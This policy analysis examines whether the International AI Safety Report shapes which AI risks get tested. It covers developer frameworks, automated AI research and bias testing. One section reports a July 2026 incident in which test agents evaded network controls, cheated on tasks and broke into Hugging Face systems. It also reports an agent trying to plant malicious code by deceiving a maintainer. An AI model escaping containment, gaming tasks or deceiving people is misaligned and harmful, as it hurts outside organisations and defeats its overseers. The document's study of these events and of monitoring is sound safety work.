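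The choice of question sets is a more serious limitation. The researchers left out coding tests, as well as a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. Developers keep many of their most dangerous questions private, and hacking tests need a practice network rather than a questionnaire. The study is therefore good evidence that a company can't meet the Code's requirements with popular public benchmarks, but poor evidence that developers neglect to test for weapons and hacking risks. It also dates from August 2025, and developers have since changed many of the tests they use.

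Public benchmarks and developers' frameworks each cover risks that the other leaves out. A university researcher can download thousands of questions about bias and run them in an afternoon, but may have no way to check a company's tests for biological weapons risks. Outsiders therefore have the least material for studying the risks that developers treat as most serious.

### Who studies effects on society?

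After a model's release, third parties publish most of the testing for social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources published after release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. In the other 37, or about 15%, developers reported results for their own models. Seventeen of those covered only the developers' own models, and 20 also covered other companies' models.

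These are counts of sources, so a study with a thousand participants counts the same as a test with fifty prompts. They also leave out what developers reported at release, which the researchers examined separately. Some of the researchers had contributed to the models or evaluations they studied, though they applied the same procedure to all of them.

This division of labour has some advantages. A hospital or a university may understand how people use a model better than its developer does, and neither has a product to protect. But outsiders usually start testing after the model is public, too late to affect its release. Their results can still shape the next version or persuade customers to leave.

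### Why developers test for automated AI research

Half of the 12 frameworks cover AI that does AI research, but the Report's chapter on risks has no heading for it. Bengio and colleagues discuss it mainly as a reason that AI capabilities might improve dramatically faster by 2030. The Report sorts risks by how harm comes about, and automated research doesn't directly harm anyone. Faster research could produce models that help criminals, escape control or replace accountants, so the subject cuts across all three categories. It would have fitted better under the interim report's "cross-cutting risk factors".

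Developers have a practical reason to treat automated AI research as a separate domain. If AI speeds up research, every other danger may arrive sooner, and safeguards may be needed earlier than planned. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its threshold, and adds that automated AI research is easier to assess than automated research in other fields, such as energy or weapons. Developers can also observe it within their own companies.

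The interest extends beyond American companies. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of uncontrolled AI research, along with self-replication, deception, manipulation and cyberattacks.

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. The normal rate is the fastest the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.

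Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the rate, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because experiments also need computing power.

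On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

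The episode also shows that a framework can cover a risk that no test of a single model could measure. Anthropic based its decision partly on how fast its whole research programme was moving. Economists study labour markets in a similar way, by following a trend and asking how much of it is due to AI.

### Are the frameworks too narrow?

Developers defend narrow frameworks mainly by arguing that the most severe risks should come first. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and Google DeepMind aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. A company can correct a biased model after release, but it can't undo the release of a pathogen that its model helped someone make. If every harm could stop a release, companies would either release nothing or start to ignore their own rules.

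OpenAI's criteria are the most explicit. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company treats a capability as relevant only if the danger meets all five criteria of being plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Job losses may not meet at least two of these, since they are hard to measure by testing a model and usually build up over years. Biased hiring is easier to measure, but it may not count as novel because human recruiters discriminated long before AI.

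Critics can reply that severity depends on whether harm is counted per incident or in total. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and on intimate images made without consent. A threshold based on single incidents, like the one in California's law, will always miss these fake images. But if the 2.2% of people who reported such images in the Report's ten-country survey are typical, those countries have millions of victims. Testing whether a model refuses to make the images is also not difficult.

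Requiring a risk to be measurable before tracking it can also give a company less reason to fund new ways of measuring the risks it leaves out. OpenAI partly avoids this by keeping a second list of "research categories" for dangers that do not yet qualify for full tracking. A framework can also include a risk without a good test for it, as OpenAI's approach to manipulation shows. The company considers monitoring after release a better response to influence operations than evaluations before release, and describes its work on the subject as exploratory.

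The risks already in the frameworks are not always easy to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. OpenAI includes nuclear weapons on its list, though it notes that it can't fully study their development outside a classified setting. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the company's 2025 revision, criticizes the framework for containing almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, which readers have to look for in system cards. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on risk like those in aviation and nuclear power.

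The case for narrow frameworks is therefore strongest for deciding what should stop a release, and much weaker as a reason not to promise any tests for bias, dependence or fake images. A developer could commit to measuring these before every release and publishing the results, without promising to withhold a model because of them. NVIDIA's framework already works somewhat like this. It includes discrimination, and its response rises in steps, from recording the results to requiring approval by an independent committee.

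Listing more risks would not make a company careful, however. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, the same summer its framework went from two named domains to four. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. The reviewers were also concerned about the industry's turn towards military uses of AI, which neither the developers' domains nor the Report's headings cover.

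## Can a scientific consensus report change what gets tested?

A scientific review can change what gets tested, as documented cases in climate science show. There is much less evidence that the International AI Safety Report has done so. Institutes and developers had chosen their main risk domains before the interim report came out. The best-documented change in testing in 2026 followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

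### Four ways the Report could have an effect

The Report could give officials shared names for risks. If a health ministry and a testing institute both use "risks to human autonomy" to mean the same thing, they can plan a study of AI companions without first arguing about what it should cover.

A consensus report could also lend credibility to testing for a disputed risk. Suppose a civil servant asks for money to test whether models resist being shut down, and a colleague calls the idea science fiction. The civil servant can reply that a review with nominees from 29 countries devotes a section to the risk, even though the experts disagree about how likely it is.

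The second edition lists gaps in the evidence under each heading, and a research funder could turn these into a call for proposals. People who work on the Report can also bring its ideas and wording into laws that require companies to test.

Each of these would leave a different trace.

| Way | Trace it would leave | Nearest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names | A testing plan uses a category or definition that comes from the Report | California's expert report uses the three categories, but it is not a testing plan |
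| Respectability | Someone who had refused to fund a test agrees to it and cites the Report | Meta added loss of control in 2026, but presented this as part of evaluating more advanced models |
| Evidence gaps | A funder quotes a gap from the Report in a call for proposals | The Singapore Consensus builds on the Report, but it does not fund research |
| People and text in laws | Matching wording, with a credit or a shared drafter | The findings in California's Senate Bill 53 mention "malicious uses and malfunctions" |

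The respectability that the Report gives a risk is its hardest effect to trace, because the conversations that win funding usually take place in private. The funding itself is easier to see, but it is ambiguous evidence. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the Alignment Project, through which the government pays for research on risks such as loss of control. The Report may have made such spending easier to defend, but the UK institute had already put loss of control on its agenda in November 2023, before the Report existed.

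The Report's vocabulary has not spread everywhere either. In July 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, praised the UN panel's preliminary report for putting AI's unequal effects into "a shared scientific language for the first time", according to the United Nations. He was promoting the panel's work, but the International AI Safety Report had covered jobs and the global AI divide since 2024.

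### Did the tests come before the Report?

The interim report could not have prompted plans that were published before it came out in May 2024. By then, the UK institute had published an agenda that covered weapons, hacking, autonomy and societal impacts, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, or "unknown unknowns", so the company already had its own way to add categories.

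The Report therefore did not put weapons, hacking or loss of control on the first testing agendas, but it could have influenced later additions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, eight months after the Report's first edition, which had a heading for manipulation. This was also two months after the final version of the EU's Code of Practice made manipulation a compulsory risk for companies that sign it, so either document could have prompted the addition.

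Outsiders also cannot tell from dates whether the Report kept a risk on an institute's testing agenda. An institute facing budget cuts might keep testing for loss of control only because a review as well known as the Report had just covered it, and its agenda would look unchanged.

### Did testing for bias fall when the heading disappeared?

If the Report drives testing, dropping a heading should reduce testing for that risk after some delay. The second edition dropped its bias heading in February 2026, but the UK institute had narrowed its scope to exclude bias a year earlier. The same political mood may have affected both decisions. The institute's change may also have made bias look less urgent to the Report's writers, but there is no direct evidence of this.

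OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although manipulation has had a heading in every main edition of the Report. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved the subject to its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

It is harder to tell whether developers tested less for bias after February 2026. Someone would have to count the bias tests in the same companies' system cards before and after that date, and do the same for a risk that kept its heading. Suppose the number of companies reporting bias tests fell from ten to six, while the number reporting hacking tests fell from ten to seven. Because reporting fell almost as much for hacking, which kept its heading, the loss of the bias heading could explain only about one of the four companies that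 stopped reporting bias tests.

A flat count of tests after the report drops a heading would not rule out influence. A company that already has a set of questions about bias can run them on a new model for very little money, so it may continue out of habit. The first effect of dropping a heading would probably be that fewer new tests are designed for that risk.

### Why do people test for a risk that has no heading?

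The Report's risk headings do not by themselves determine what gets tested. Automated AI research has no heading, but half of the 12 developers' frameworks cover it, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of it. None of the frameworks covers labour markets, which do have a heading.

Google DeepMind had included machine learning research in its framework by May 2024, though testers could have taken the idea from the second edition's discussion of future progress. Developers can see for themselves whether AI speeds up their work, so they hardly needed a review to suggest testing for it.

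### Influence in the other direction

The Report summarises published research, and much of the research on dangerous capabilities comes from the companies and institutes that run the tests. At the front of the second edition, Bengio and colleagues list seven developments since the first. Four concern companies' tests for biological weapons risks, their analyses of cyberattacks, their safety frameworks, and models that recognise when they are being tested. Testers could hardly have learned about these four from the Report, because they had produced most of the evidence.

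Testing and the Report can reinforce each other. An institute tests for hacking because its government's security services worry about it. The Report reviews the results, and its section on hacking makes the subject look well established, which helps the institute defend its budget. A choice that a few governments made in 2023 could then persist for years without anyone reconsidering it. A risk that nobody tests for would produce few results to review, so it would get a short section or none.

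The International AI Safety Report's risk categories do not simply follow the volume of research. The report dropped bias as a category although the evidence of it had grown, and added a heading on human autonomy when the evidence on AI companions was still new.

### Other explanations for what gets tested

National security explains much of what the British and American institutes do. The UK government says the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the UK institute, and the American center's mandate prioritizes hacking and weapons. Security agencies worried about these dangers long before chatbots existed. But national security doesn't explain well why the UK institute also studies people who use chatbots for emotional support.

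Developers leave out some risks because they are hard to measure, since one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that it can be measured. In April 2025, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance as research categories because they did not yet meet its criteria. All four are relevant to loss of control. OpenAI still planned to develop tests for them, so a risk that is hard to measure can be tested later rather than dropped.

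Legal duties best explain why companies such as xAI and OpenAI now cover the EU Code's four compulsory risks, but they cannot explain the choices companies made in 2023, before these duties existed. The duties may also not apply to models that companies don't release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not apply to the model responsible for most of the breach.

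These explanations can also work together. A security agency may choose hacking as a subject, a tester may find that hacking produces clear scores, and a legislator may then require a test that already exists. The Report could strengthen the case for testing hacking at each step, but hacking would probably be tested without it. The Report had more room to influence whether risks to human autonomy get tested, because no security agency promotes that subject and it is difficult to measure.

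### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tasks by finding the solutions. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of this activity.

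Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Observers told Booth that the attack was the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario.

Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as a situation where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The incident does not refute that judgment, because OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the same day a security alert led it to investigate. But it weakens one of their reasons, that AI agents coped badly with long tasks and obstacles, because these agents kept finding ways around obstacles for days.

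The incident also spans two of the Report's risk categories. Tests of hacking ability belong under malicious use, since they estimate what a criminal could do with a model, but no criminal was involved in this breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, and later understood that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. In the Report's terms, a test for malicious use had caused a malfunction. A team that tested only for hacking ability could have recorded a high score and missed the misalignment, which is more worrying.

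### What testers changed afterwards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident a week after OpenAI disclosed its involvement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test on seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

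Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. The institute tested it in 43 runs, so the rate was about one in five. This is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and some of the tasks were set up wrongly. The institute also does not know when the agents realised they were dealing with real people.

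Both organisations changed how they test.

| Practice | OpenAI | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Compulsory for tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools | New monitoring that can block actions during a test |
| Internet access | More isolation for higher-risk work | Staff must justify access instead of allowing it by default |
| Difficult tasks | More training that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is impossible | Checks that the intended solution works |
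| Looking for misbehaviour | A new test of how often a model attacks the systems around it | An audit of earlier tests |

OpenAI's new test is a propensity evaluation. The company found that a model's tendency to attack its surroundings could fall more than 100-fold from its level under test conditions when the model ran with the instructions and software ChatGPT customers get. The result is reassuring about ChatGPT but not about research models a company runs internally with fewer safeguards.

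OpenAI also paused some of its training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

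These changes are good evidence that an incident can alter testing. They came within weeks, and both organisations gave their own incidents as a reason. The cause is still not entirely clear, because OpenAI also cited the abilities of its forthcoming model, Astra, which had come close to the company's critical threshold for hacking.

Most of the changes concern how to run a test safely, not which risks to test for. Loss of control was already on both organisations' agendas, but naming the risk in a report or in a company's own framework had not been enough to get these tests monitored. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

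The Report may have helped people interpret what they saw. Researchers had spent years describing how an agent might pursue the wrong goal, and the Report had brought that work to governments. The UK institute now warns that harm can come from agents that exceed their authority inside a laboratory, as well as from people who misuse public models. This closely resembles the Report's distinction between malfunctions and malicious use, but the distinction is so common that the institute could have taken it from elsewhere.

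### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026. OpenAI had described its changes almost four weeks earlier, so the brief did not cause them. In the brief, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, identified three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These closely match the conditions in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs.

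The panel's definition of loss of control, however, requires only that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, so it covers situations from which they later recover. The July incident comes much closer to meeting this definition than the Report's. Its wording is also closer to the EU Code's. Although Bengio helped to lead all three projects, they do not share a single definition.

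The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* introduces the brief, which reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected security practices, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

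In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this emphasis. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem with models. They would rather hold companies liable, which does not require settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

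The disagreement affects what gets tested, because someone who blames the model will measure how often it breaks rules, while someone who blames the company will inspect its monitoring, access controls and handling of warnings. The critics have a strong case on oversight, since an OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. But the models' tendencies matter too. Some agents that came across the attack refused to take part, which would be hard to explain if the setting alone determined what they did. Testers can measure this difference between agents without deciding whether a model has intentions.

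The brief could still affect future tests by making loss of control seem like a legitimate concern to governments that had ignored it. Its influence would be hard to separate from that of the incident, which had been in the news for two months before the brief came out.

### What the climate panel changed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for a scientific review of this kind. According to SpaceDaily, UN advisers had it in mind in September 2024 when they proposed an AI panel to brief governments on emerging risks and identify research needs. Like the International AI Safety Report, the IPCC reviews existing research and does none of its own.

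The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming had a traceable effect on research. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C and invited the IPCC to report on that level of warming in 2018. Existing climate experiments were not designed to compare 1.5°C with 2°C. After the invitation, climate modellers set up a project called HAPPI to simulate the difference, and gave the forthcoming IPCC report as their reason. This kind of evidence is missing for the International AI Safety Report.

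But HAPPI began before the IPCC had published any of its review. Governments had asked a precise question with a deadline, and researchers wanted to answer it in time. Bengio's mandate is much more general. If governments asked how often AI agents exceed their permissions in real use, and wanted an answer in two years, testers would have a similar reason to start measuring.

The IPCC has a more direct effect on measurement through its guidelines for counting greenhouse gas emissions, which countries in the Paris Agreement must use when they report their emissions. The International AI Safety Report does not set testing methods, and no treaty refers to it, so it cannot affect testing in the same way.

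### Experts, trust and access

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and what policy should achieve. Haas studied the cleanup of the Mediterranean in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments had worried mainly about oil from ships, but marine scientists persuaded them to address pollution from land too, such as sewage and industrial waste. Some of these scientists gained influence inside their governments, and Haas found that those governments adopted stronger controls.

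If the same pattern held in AI, countries with people close to the Report would test for more of its risks. The UK, which provides part of the secretariat, tests for risks under most of the Report's headings, while the United States, which no longer has a nominee, tests under few. This fits Haas's account, but the UK chose most of its agenda before the Report existed, and the two governments also differ politically. The experts around the Report lack some of the shared beliefs Haas described, since they disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger.

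David Cash and colleagues argued in 2003 that scientific advice is more likely to affect decisions if the people involved find it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible advice rests on sound evidence, salient advice bears on a decision someone has to make, and legitimate advice comes from a process that treats different interests fairly. Improving one of these qualities can damage another.

The second edition's narrower scope made it more salient to people who test the most advanced models, but less so to anyone worried about biased hiring. Dobbe had already complained that the first edition did not explain how its writers chose the risks or whether the list was complete, which is an objection to its legitimacy. Giving Bengio the final say protects the science from governments, but it also gives a government that dislikes the result less reason to feel bound by it.

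Bengio chairs the Report, and his own campaigning could add to this problem. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published in September 2026, calls for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI. The Report avoids such recommendations, and its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent the Chair's views. A sceptical official may still find it hard to separate the Report from the Chair's campaigning. But Bengio can get a hearing at the Security Council, which few scientific reviews manage by themselves.

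In the 2024 paper *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Oxford and elsewhere doubted that one body could be quick, scientifically focused and politically legitimate at the same time. They proposed a broad assessment led by the UN and a separate, independent one on the risks of advanced AI. Governments now have roughly that arrangement, though Bengio has a leading position in both assessments.

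The comparison with climate science is weakest on access to evidence. A university can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but AI developers own the models, decide who sees them before release and hold the records of how people use them. Even when a review identifies missing evidence, outside researchers may have no way to collect it. AI models also change within months, while an IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. A test that is informative this year may be too easy by the time the next edition of the AI report discusses it.

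### Is it a consensus report?

The International AI Safety Report is a consensus report only in a limited sense, because its Chair can publish it over the objections of government nominees. By contrast, IPCC member governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, so those summaries have a form of political agreement that the Report lacks.

The Report's writers mostly agree about what researchers have found and where experts differ, but the Report does not offer a single view of how likely the worst outcomes are. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreements. The IPCC also documents both, and rates how much evidence supports a finding and how far experts agree about it.

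Disagreement can be a good reason to run a test. If half the experts think a model might resist being shut down and the other half think the idea is absurd, an institute can learn something useful by testing for it. Deciding which result should stop a release is much harder, because the two groups would choose different thresholds.
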